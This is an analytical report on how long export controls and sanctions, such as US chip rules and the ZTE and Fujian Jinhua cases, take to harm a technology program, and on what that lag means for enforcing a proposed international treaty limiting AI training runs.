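# How Long Export Controls and Sanctions Take to Damage a Technology Program

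## What export controls and sanctions do, and why their speed matters to an AI agreement

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sanctions are penalties that restrict dealings with a particular person, company or country, most often by limiting access to money and banks. Governments use both to slow a rival's technological progress. The United States has restricted two Chinese companies, the telecommunications equipment maker Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. A group of countries cut back exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and US rules have since limited the AI chips that Chinese buyers can get. Denial means using either method to cut a target off from goods, parts, services or computing power.

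Export controls and sanctions seldom do damage at once, because a company that loses a supplier still has stock in its warehouse, and a factory that cannot buy another machine keeps running the ones it has. Governments can often accept a delay of a year or two, because they are trying to hold back an industry over a decade. The delay would matter more under an agreement between states to limit AI development. A state that broke the agreement would be working toward a single result, a trained AI model, which it would still have if it later ran short of chips.

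### How an export control works

The US system matters most here because so much of the technology behind advanced chips is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also decides on licenses and pursues companies that ship without one. The Congressional Research Service (2022), which does research for the US Congress, describes BIS as the chair of a process that also includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

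Some export controls apply to particular goods and others to particular buyers (Khan, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, 2020). The Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical features, and anyone sending a listed good to a controlled destination needs a license, whoever the customer is. The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. A listing can extend the license requirement to everything under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), including goods that unlisted buyers in the same place could buy without a license. BIS began the list in 1997 to stop diversion to programs for weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016), and the grounds later widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Under the test in a BIS notice, officials deciding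 on a listing need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", rather than proof of a crime.

How much a license requirement restricts exports depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", the usual policy for the Entity List, officials refuse by default, while under case-by-case review they may well approve. A change in review policy can therefore make a nearly unobtainable chip purchasable while it stays on the control list. BIS made such a change in January 2026 for certain advanced AI chips bound for China, the law firm Pillsbury reported.

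Khan's account of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker, shows a listing at its most effective. BIS listed the company in 2018 over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the US firm Micron. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its machines. Staff of the US equipment maker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, engineers from three other suppliers soon followed, and the company halted operations in 2019. The timing of the listing probably explains much of that speed, since a half-equipped plant has no working production line and little stockpile.

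US law does not obviously apply to a chip that a factory in Taiwan sells to a customer in China. One rule extends US law to foreign goods if American content makes up more than a set share of their value. Khan gives that share as 25 percent for many chips bound for China, as of 2020. But design work does not count toward the share once a foreign factory has turned the design into a physical chip, so a processor designed by a US firm and made in Taiwan can fall outside the rule.

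The foreign direct product rule covers that gap by regulating goods according to how they are made rather than what they contain. If a foreign factory makes a good directly from specified US technology or software, or on certain US-made equipment, US rules apply to the good even if it never enters the United States. Every chip factory uses at least some American equipment. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) concluded that the version of the rule in force since October 2022 reached every leading-edge graphics processor in the world.

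Export controls do not always stop the shipments they legally cover, though. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates without a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The shipments were worth about $72 million and ran from September 2020 to September 2024. The penalty may deter other exporters, but it came more than a year and a half after the last delivery.

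Controls can also restrict the work people do. Rasser and Wolf describe a US rule that barred Americans from servicing equipment already installed in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They expected the rule to do outsized damage because the machines need frequent maintenance. It did not apply to Japanese or Dutch engineers working for companies outside the United States.

Financial sanctions restrict money and property. The US Treasury keeps a list of "specially designated nationals", and Americans must freeze the assets of anyone on it and, with some exceptions, refuse to deal with them. An Entity List listing is narrower. According to BIS guidance, it does not by itself stop a bank from wiring money to a listed company, although a bank that knowingly finances an illegal shipment also breaks the rules. A company on the Entity List can still borrow, pay its staff and sell its products,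 even as it loses access to particular things it needs to make them. A financial sanction can make all of these activities harder at once, but it does not specifically restrict the use of chips the target already has.

### AI chips, training runs and the few firms that supply them

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until its output fits a very large body of examples. This process, called a training run, consists almost entirely of simple arithmetic. Developers measure its size by the number of operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, a 3 followed by 24 zeros.

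An AI chip is a processor that does many of these operations in parallel. Most descend from graphics processors, or GPUs. Chips are usually compared with the H100, from the US company Nvidia, which can do 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. An "H100-equivalent" is that much computing power from any mix of chips. Frontier developers, those building the most capable models, connect thousands of chips for a single run. Dividing the size of the run by the combined speed of its chips gives its length, but the result needs significant corrections.

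An AI model requires chips, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that chips are the easiest of the three to control because they are physical objects and because specialized chips far outperform other hardware for AI.

AI chips also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs the great majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory an AI chip needs beside its processor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).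 Dutch, Japanese and American firms supply 90 percent of the world's equipment for advanced chip factories, according to Rasser and Wolf.

Cost is part of the reason for this concentration. The machines also depend on one another. A printing machine is of little use without the tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of the chip, and only a handful of specialists make each type of tool. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of the engineers who build and maintain the equipment. China fell well short of the targets for domestic chip production that it set in 2015, and Rasser and Wolf did not think that money alone would close the gap. By 2025, however, Scher and colleagues noted an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produced some notable AI chips, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes large state efforts to extend it. A supplier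 has the most leverage over products the target cannot yet make, and which products those are changes from year to year.

### What an agreement might forbid

Denial matters mainly to AI agreements that forbid something, rather than to those for sharing knowledge of AI's risks or pooling chips for a common project. The proposal by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, is an unusually complete example, with a draft treaty text and a commentary on each article. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think this outcome is likely on the present course. Many experts disagree about the odds, but readers don't have to share the fear to use the draft as a test of whether denial would work.

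Its central rule is a ceiling on the size of training runs.

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

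The ceiling is deliberately low. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, so a forbidden run need not be unusual. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate a fixed ceiling would permit steadily more capable models, so the draft also bans much AI research. Because the FLOP total is only a proxy for danger, any calculation of how long a violator needs to reach a dangerous result is uncertain too.

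The draft would enforce the ceiling by controlling chips. Within 120 days of its entry into force, each state would have to find every cluster of more than 16 chips and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. The draft sets the limit at 16 because that many H100s would need about two years to reach the ceiling. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center. Exports of AI chips and chip-making machines to states outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial, the formula BIS uses. Scher and colleagues believe that data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are much less sure that smaller ones could be found.

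Harack and colleagues are more cautious about checking what the chips are doing. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, though a few years of serious work might make it possible. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread a large run over many small sites with little loss. The draft requires chips to be switched off where inspectors cannot be sure how a facility is using them. That might be enough for declared data centers, but it does not address hidden ones.

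The draft sets short deadlines for suspected violations. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must open the site within 24 hours of the treaty's Executive Council calling for an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so as drafted either could block a finding against itself. A separate article lets each state take Protective Actions on credible evidence, subject to later review by the Council.

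Under the draft agreement, force is a last resort, to be used only after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". If export controls and sanctions take two years to do damage and the violator needs only a few months, every serious violation is time-sensitive, and the milder penalties would be skipped when they are most needed. The draft's commentary also cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons program despite UN sanctions.

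No such agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues say the political will for one does not exist, and they propose building up to one in stages.

### Breakout time

The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control. In the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, it meant how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal tried to lengthen it so that other governments would have time to react.

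For AI, breakout time is how long a violator, either a state or a developer that a state shelters, needs to get from starting the forbidden work to having a finished model. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement is vulnerable to a fast breakout. It lets existing chips remain, under inspection, so that people can keep using today's AI systems, but a state that seized control of its own data centers could start the forbidden work at once. They estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They still chose the more permissive version, and rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

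An export control stops the next shipment of chips, the next spare part or the next visit from a service engineer, but a country that violates an AI agreement with its data center already full may need none of these for some time. The control also starts late, because the training run is already under way when the other parties detect it. It therefore matters whether denying supplies would hurt the violator before it finishes the forbidden model.

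## How to define and measure the lag

The lag is the time from the decision to impose controls or sanctions until a specified, measurable loss in the target's program. The starting date is ambiguous because a government may announce a policy months before it writes the rule, and the rule may take effect later still. The end date depends on which loss is measured, since prices can jump within days of a ban while factory output holds up for years. Two analysts who agree on every fact of a case can therefore report lags that differ by more than a year.

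### When the clock starts

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, settled with the US government over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. The settlement included a denial order, a seven-year ban on dealing in US goods, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended on condition that ZTE kept to the terms. ZTE then assured BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved, although nearly all of them had received their full bonuses. In March 2018 BIS gave notice that it proposed to activate the ban. Its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* did so on 15 April, with immediate effect. On 9 May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped (Chan, *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*, 2018).

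| Starting event | Date | Time until ZTE's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| BIS approves the settlement, with the ban suspended | 23 March 2017 | 13.5 months |
| BIS gives notice that it may activate the ban | 13 March 2018 | 57 days |
| BIS activates the ban | 15 April 2018 | 24 days |

The decision to deny came on 15 April, so the lag itself is 24 days. BIS could move that fast only because it already had a finished order, so 24 days is a poor starting point for estimating how long the United States would need against a company with no earlier settlement.

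Measuring the lag from the date a rule takes effect can give a negative number. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that trade affected by the restrictions on exports to Russia that came into force after April 2022 had begun to fall many months before those restrictions took effect. Governments had promised further sanctions from the first day of the war, and they tended to restrict products that another country had already restricted, so traders could guess what was coming. Two-thirds of the import loss that the paper traced to these later sanctions came from goods that remained legal to ship throughout 2022 and 2023.

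Advance warning can also lengthen the lag, because buyers who expect a ban will stock up. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much sellers fear the coming rule and how eager buyers are to buy before it takes effect.

### Which loss counts

An analyst can measure the damage by imports, output, quality, prices or the target's position against its rivals. Imports are the easiest to follow because customs offices publish the figures monthly, but a fall in imports does no harm while the target has enough stockpiled. Output is closer to what a government cares about. In advanced technology, quality and competitive position matter even more, and they usually take the longest to change.

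The US chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 produced very different readings on these measures. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, collects several of them. Some Chinese online shops were asking about three times Nvidia's price for one of its gaming cards soon after the company limited sales there in October 2023. SMIC warned in February 2023, four months after the first controls, that trouble getting equipment might delay mass production at a new plant by one or two quarters. Yet later that year a new Huawei phone contained an advanced chip widely attributed to SMIC. The lag was therefore days or weeks when measured by price and months when measured by new factory capacity, while the quality of SMIC's best chip showed no visible loss.

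CSIS rightly treats the price of gaming cards as a nuisance for consumers rather than a strategic effect. For an AI agreement, the relevant loss occurs when a developer can no longer finish the forbidden training run. Falling imports or rising prices may be early signs of that, but a developer can still finish a run despite both.

### What would have happened anyway

The loss from a restriction is the gap between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). If a chipmaker's output grows by 10 percent in the year after a ban, the ban may still have reduced its output substantially, because it might otherwise have grown by 40 percent. If output falls, the cause may be a weak market rather than the ban.

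Economists usually use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the restrictions, and the choice of group can change the result considerably. In *From Imposition to Lifting*, Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026) studied trade between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2019 and found that complete trade sanctions reduced trade between the sanctioning countries and the target by about 58 percent. Their estimate of the effect was about 50 percent larger than the one from the traditional method on the same data.

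The difference arises because the traditional method partly compares newly sanctioned pairs of countries with pairs sanctioned earlier, whose trade had already changed as a result. It can also mix the effect of imposing sanctions with the effect of lifting them. *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) used the traditional method and also found large falls in trade while sanctions were in force, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt. But the 58 percent figure covers only direct trade between the two sides, so a target that buys the same goods through a third country has lost less than that.

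A single technology program is much harder to assess, because there are only a handful of advanced chipmakers and none of them is a good comparison for another. The practical options are to compare the target with its own plans from before the ban, or with a similar company that the ban didn't cover. Both can exaggerate the loss, because company plans tend to be optimistic and a similar company may have gained customers from the ban on its rival.

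### The components of the lag

The lag has four components:

- rule time, from the decision until an enforceable rule is in effect;
- the time to close gaps, such as suppliers in countries that have not yet joined or products that the first rule missed;
- months of cover, the time the target can run on its stockpile;
- substitution, the extra time it gains by finding other sellers, making the goods itself or redesigning its products to do without them.

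These components overlap, so adding up four estimates will usually give too high a figure. A company looks for substitutes while still using its stock, and governments close gaps during the same months. The first two components also affect the third, since a slow rule gives the target time to buy. According to CSIS, Chinese chipmakers bought Dutch and Japanese equipment during the long interval before those countries' controls fully took effect.

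Months of cover can be worked out with one line of arithmetic:

months of cover = stock / (monthly need − supply still arriving)

The supply still arriving includes anything that reaches the target after the ban, whether under license, through smugglers or from a middleman in another country. The illegal part is often called leakage.

A hypothetical company holds 12 million parts and uses 1 million a month. After the ban, leakage brings in 0.25 million a month, so the stock shrinks by 0.75 million a month and lasts 16 months.

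Now suppose the rule takes 10 months to come into force, and during that time the company buys 0.5 million more parts each month than it uses. It enters the ban with 17 million parts instead of 12 million. The extra 5 million parts last 6.7 months, so the stock runs out 22.7 months after the ban begins, or almost 33 months after the decision. That is more than double the 16-month lag if the rule had taken effect immediately.

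| Leakage per month | Lag if the ban takes effect at once | Lag with a 10-month wait and extra buying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 27 months |
| 0.25 million | 16 months | 33 months |
| 0.5 million | 24 months | 44 months |
| 0.75 million | 48 months | 78 months |
| 1 million | No shortage | No shortage |

If leakage meets the whole need, the stock never shrinks and the damage never comes. The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. If leakage is about 0.25 million and the analyst is wrong by 0.1 million either way, the first column ranges only from 14 to 18 months. The same error around 0.75 million gives a range of 34 to 80 months. This sensitivity is a problem because leakage is the number smugglers work hardest to hide.

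Substitutes count as additional supply in the same formula, usually after a delay. Suppose the ban takes effect at once and a domestic factory begins to deliver 0.5 million parts a month after the first year. The company has 3 million parts left by then and uses up 0.25 million of them a month, so they last until month 24 instead of month 16. A factory that delivered 0.75 million a month would prevent the shortage.

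The formula gives the date the stock runs out, which is not always when the loss begins. A cautious manager may ration parts early and accept a small fall in output to avoid a large one later. If the company cuts production by a fifth from the start, the loss begins on the first day but is much smaller. The company's need drops to 0.8 million a month, and the original stock lasts nearly 22 months instead of 16.

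Real products also need many different parts, and the formula has to be applied to each one. Production stops when the first part without a substitute runs out, so a large average stockpile can be misleading.

### How the damage develops over time

Damage from export controls and sanctions tends to follow one of four patterns. One is a sudden stop, which is likely when the target has almost no stock of something essential or when its factory depends on outsiders who can leave at once.

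A sharp fall followed by recovery is typical of a target that is badly prepared but can adapt. *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2012) explains the pattern with a simple model of a country that exports some goods and imports others. If sanctions cut off all trade overnight, its people can consume only what the country already makes, which is far too much of the export good and too little of everything else. At first, they are worse off than if the country had never traded. As workers and capital move into making the missing goods, living standards partly recover. Complying also becomes less attractive over time, because the country would have to pay to reorganize its economy again.

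The record of past sanctions is, on its own, weak evidence that damage fades. In a standard dataset of sanctions since 1945, 55 percent of the successes came within the first two years, whereas 62 percent of the failures lasted more than four. That pattern seems to fit fading damage, but sanctions normally end when they succeed, so the long episodes are largely those where the target was stubborn from the beginning.

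*Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013) addresses the effect over time more directly. It uses a statistical model of Iran's economy, based on annual data from 1961 to 2008, and treats an oil boycott as a sudden drop in oil income. The model shows significant effects on imports, investment, income and government spending. The resulting pressure toward democracy was significant only in the first two years, and it reversed after six or seven. An earlier version of the paper put the period of effect at two to four years, which suggests the exact length is unreliable. With fewer than 50 yearly observations from one oil exporter, the study is better evidence for the general pattern of an early effect that later reverses than for any particular number. It also concerns a whole economy and its politics, and a technology program may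 adjust faster or slower.

Another reason for caution is that this model of trade omits stockpiles, so all the damage occurs on the first day. With a large stockpile, production looks normal until the stock is gone and then drops, as happened to Huawei's phone business. The drop may be small if the target has used the time to find substitutes.

The fourth shape is a gap that widens slowly. A chip factory may improve its products using its old machines while competitors that can buy the newest ones pull ahead. CSIS quotes a former vice president of TSMC who expected SMIC to reach a more advanced generation of chips with the equipment it already had, though probably with more defective chips and higher costs. The damage may not become visible in any single month, so an analyst has to choose a threshold in advance, such as the date when the company falls two years behind its leading rival.

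The conclusion of an assessment can therefore depend on when officials make it. An official who assesses a control after six months will probably overestimate its long-term effect on a target that adapts quickly and underestimate it on one with a large stockpile.

Adjustment can also outlast the sanctions. Kwon and colleagues found that trade rose above its earlier level after sanctions of six years or less ended, but showed little sign of returning to that level after longer ones, probably because both sides had settled on other partners by then. A supplier that withholds its goods for many years may therefore have little trade left to restrict.

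### The fastest cases: ZTE and Fujian Jinhua

ZTE stopped its major operations within weeks because its products depended on core American components. The ban cut it off from Qualcomm's chips and from optical components made by companies such as Lumentum, BNN Bloomberg reported. ZTE had no permitted way to buy these parts, although it said in a company filing quoted in *ZTE announces its major operating activities have ceased* (2018) that it still had "sufficient cash".

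The order was also exceptionally broad. It barred anyone from supplying ZTE with goods under US jurisdiction, and from installing, maintaining or repairing the American equipment ZTE already owned. It also restricted what ZTE itself could do, including using, storing and selling US goods. ZTE may therefore have stopped partly to obey the order, while it still had usable parts. It had strong reasons to obey because it hoped for a settlement, which it reached in July after about three months of paralysis. A state that had already decided to break an AI agreement would have much less reason to cooperate, so the 24 days are probably a poor guide to how fast it would run short of parts.

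The case of the memory chip maker Fujian Jinhua is easier to interpret as a shortage. The US government announced the company's listing on 29 October 2018, and it took effect the next day, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018). The company was still in trial production, according to the South China Morning Post. Its pilot line made about 5,000 usable wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, and the company was months away from a planned 60,000.

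Foreign suppliers were still building the factory and teaching its staff to run it. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that ASML left within days of the American firms and abandoned work on a second production line. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which was developing Jinhua's memory technology, suspended the work on 31 October. By January, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent had left, BusinessDay reported. The plant was also running out of imported materials, and people familiar with the company expected production to stop by March 2019. Khan's account confirms that operations halted that year. The expansion needed the foreign engineers on site, so its lag was a few days. The pilot line could run until its materials ran out, so its lag was about five months if the forecast was right.

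Later that year Jinhua was reportedly offering foreign chipmakers the use of its new plant in return for technology (Lin, *Its rise cut short, Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua reportedly seeks foreign 'white knight'*). It even considered Micron, which had accused it of theft. A US judge acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges in 2024 (Air Freight News, *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*). The company recovered from the sudden stop, but this took more than five years. The Korea Times (2024) reported that by November 2024 Jinhua was selling DDR4, an older type of memory, at half the price of the major manufacturers. Tom's Hardware noted that it had raised its output while still under US restrictions.

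China kept making memory chips after Jinhua was stopped. In November 2018, Bloomberg quoted analysts who said most market watchers expected both Jinhua and a second Chinese company, now called CXMT, to be forced out of the business. CXMT instead grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. American equipment companies began withdrawing their staff from its factories in February 2025, much as they had left Jinhua, and TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) predicted setbacks to its technology, output and production quality over two years. But CXMT had working production lines and experienced staff of its own, and by August 2026 its capacity was about 300,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026). These capacity figures don't show whether CXMT would have grown faster or made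 better chips without the restrictions.

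## How long it takes to write the rules and close the gaps in them

Writing the rules is often quick, and in the United States an export control can take effect on the day officials announce it. But the first version has usually missed something important, and the US government and its allies have then taken from nine months to more than three and a half years to deal with the omission.

### What the law requires

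Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, collect comments and wait before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from these steps, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS therefore tends to issue "interim final rules", which bind exporters before BIS collects comments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its main controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China on 7 October 2022. Some commenters asked for more notice in future. The bureau (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

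BIS can move even faster by writing to individual companies. It notified Nvidia and its US rival AMD of new export limits in late August 2022, about six weeks before the general rule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

US law thus requires almost no delay before a rule takes effect, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often gives some notice. Its October 2023 chip rule took effect a month after release. In August 2025, BIS ended a privilege that let some foreign chipmakers equip their Chinese factories without licenses, and gave them 120 days to apply for licenses, according to its *News and Updates* (2026).

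### Chips designed to fit under the limit

BIS rates an AI chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The October 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

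Nvidia kept its chips' processing power but slowed the connections between them. The A800, a version of the older A100, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, a version of the H100, at 300, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The H800 had more than three times the rule's processing threshold, but its slower connection kept it legal to sell in China. According to CSIS, BIS had underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips, and had relied on a connection speed that manufacturers could easily lower or make adjustable.

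BIS released the fix on 17 October 2023, and it generally took effect on 17 November, a little over 13 months after the original rule. The new version dropped the connection-speed test. It also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they packed enough processing into a small area, and extended the controls to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China.

BIS spent part of that year on necessary work. It had received 43 sets of comments on 78 topics, and it reworked the chip limits with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. One commenter complained that the 2022 rule affected tens of millions of items, and another said that BIS staff did not seem ready to explain it. BIS denied that only a handful of specialists could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculation. A government that rushes a rule on a complicated technology may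 have to spend the next year fixing it.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised to be quicker next time. If a company redesigned a chip around the limit so that it could still do AI work, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia had another such chip, the H20, which it designed to fit under the 2023 limits. The US government restricted the H20 only in the spring of 2025, about 18 months after the rule it was built around. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules* reported that Nvidia and AMD then wrote down billions of dollars' worth of AI processors. Officials were soon arguing over whether to let the H20 back into China, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

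### Machines from Japan and the Netherlands

The October 2022 controls stopped American companies from equipping China's advanced chip factories, but Japanese and Dutch companies could continue. The most important machines they sold were for DUV lithography, which prints chips with deep ultraviolet light. DUV is older than extreme ultraviolet lithography, but a factory can make finer patterns with it by exposing the same layer several times.

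In late January 2023 the United States reached a deal with both countries to restrict such exports. Japan issued its rules in May, and they took effect in July, according to *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress* (Hogan, 2023). Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures, dates the Japanese announcement to 23 May.

*Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) states that the Dutch government announced the measure to parliament on 8 March 2023 and published the order on 30 June. The order took effect on 1 September 2023, under Article 6 of *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023). This was about seven months after the deal and almost 11 months after the US controls. Hogan incorrectly says that the Netherlands issued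 the rules in September 2023 and put them into effect on 1 January 2024.

Nine weeks of that time passed between publication and the starting date. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the notice would help the affected companies by giving them time to adapt. It also gave Chinese customers time to take delivery before the rules took effect.

Later Dutch changes suggest that such waits are mostly a matter of choice. The government announced on 6 September 2024 that it would control more DUV machines, and the rule took effect the next day (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). On 15 January 2025 it announced a further expansion, which included some measuring and inspection equipment and took effect on 1 April (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). Under the September 2024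 order, the earlier rules still applied to licenses the government had already granted (Staatscourant, 2024), so the last shipment may come after new rules take effect.

The allied delay accounts for only part of what SMIC achieved in 2023. SMIC had been able to make 7-nanometer chips since 2021, before any of these rules existed, according to findings by the analysis firm TechInsights that Hogan cites. The delay had more effect on how many machines SMIC could buy, and therefore on how many chips it could make.

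### Memory for AI chips

Export controls reached high-bandwidth memory (HBM) later than they reached processors. The 2022 and 2023 rules focused on processors, and neither placed a country-wide restriction on HBM. Chinese companies could keep buying it in "massive volumes", according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, got most of its HBM from Samsung in South Korea.

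High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was an obvious candidate for an export control. A processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data, and one industry analyst estimated that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM.

BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China on 2 December 2024, almost 26 months after the first controls. The rule sets a limit of 3.3 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the memory's area. HBM2, the 2016 generation, falls below the limit, so sellers can still export it to China under strict conditions. For anything newer, officials refuse licenses by default. The foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to the two Korean manufacturers, SK Hynix and Samsung, because they use American equipment. The rule took effect immediately, with a compliance date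 of 31 December for certain items, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

The same package addressed several other gaps. American equipment makers had been able to supply Chinese factories from plants abroad, as long as no Americans took part. SMIC had joined an advanced factory to an older one with a bridge that carried wafers between them, so equipment bought for the older factory was in effect part of the same plant. BIS also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, including some that CSIS ties to Huawei's supplier network.

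### The Affiliates Rule

From its creation until September 2025, the Entity List covered only the companies it named, so exporters could still sell to a listed company's wholly owned subsidiary if BIS had not listed the subsidiary too. The US Treasury had long closed this gap in its financial sanctions with a simple rule that automatically covers any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties.

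BIS adopted the same test in the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. Six weeks later, on 10 November, it suspended the rule for a year as part of a deal in which China paused its new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would extend their trade truce to 10 January 2027, and on 9 November BIS extended the suspension to the same date. The National Law Review (2026), the source for this timeline, predicts that the rule will remain a bargaining tool whether or not it returns on schedule.

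If the Affiliates Rule does return then, it will have been in force for 42 of its first 468 days. This shows that a gap can stay open after a government publishes the rule meant to close it. Some large companies are already changing their contracts to prepare for the rule, but exporters can still sell to unlisted subsidiaries.

### Rented computing power

Controls on chip sales do not stop a company from using the chips over the internet. For example, a Chinese developer can rent time on Nvidia chips in a data center in Malaysia and train a model there without importing anything. BIS advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

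The gap in the chip controls became public in March 2023, five months after the first rule, when the *Financial Times* reported that iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company on the Entity List, was renting the A100 chips it could not buy. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* used the report as its example of how Chinese companies got around the rule. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that the practice might spread if foreign chips' lead over Chinese ones grew. Reuters later found more than 50 public tender documents that showed Chinese organizations using or seeking restricted chips through American cloud services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*.

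BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know that it will give Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of TPP. In H100s that is:

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) = 12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar threshold, about 750 chips. That is low by commercial standards, but about 47 times the 16-chip limit in the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues. A customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting work among data centers, because BIS counts their combined capacity.

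The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If the owner of a data center starts using them for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license. Separately, exporters need licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. The National Law Review (2026) notes that officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule may not end Chinese rentals altogether.

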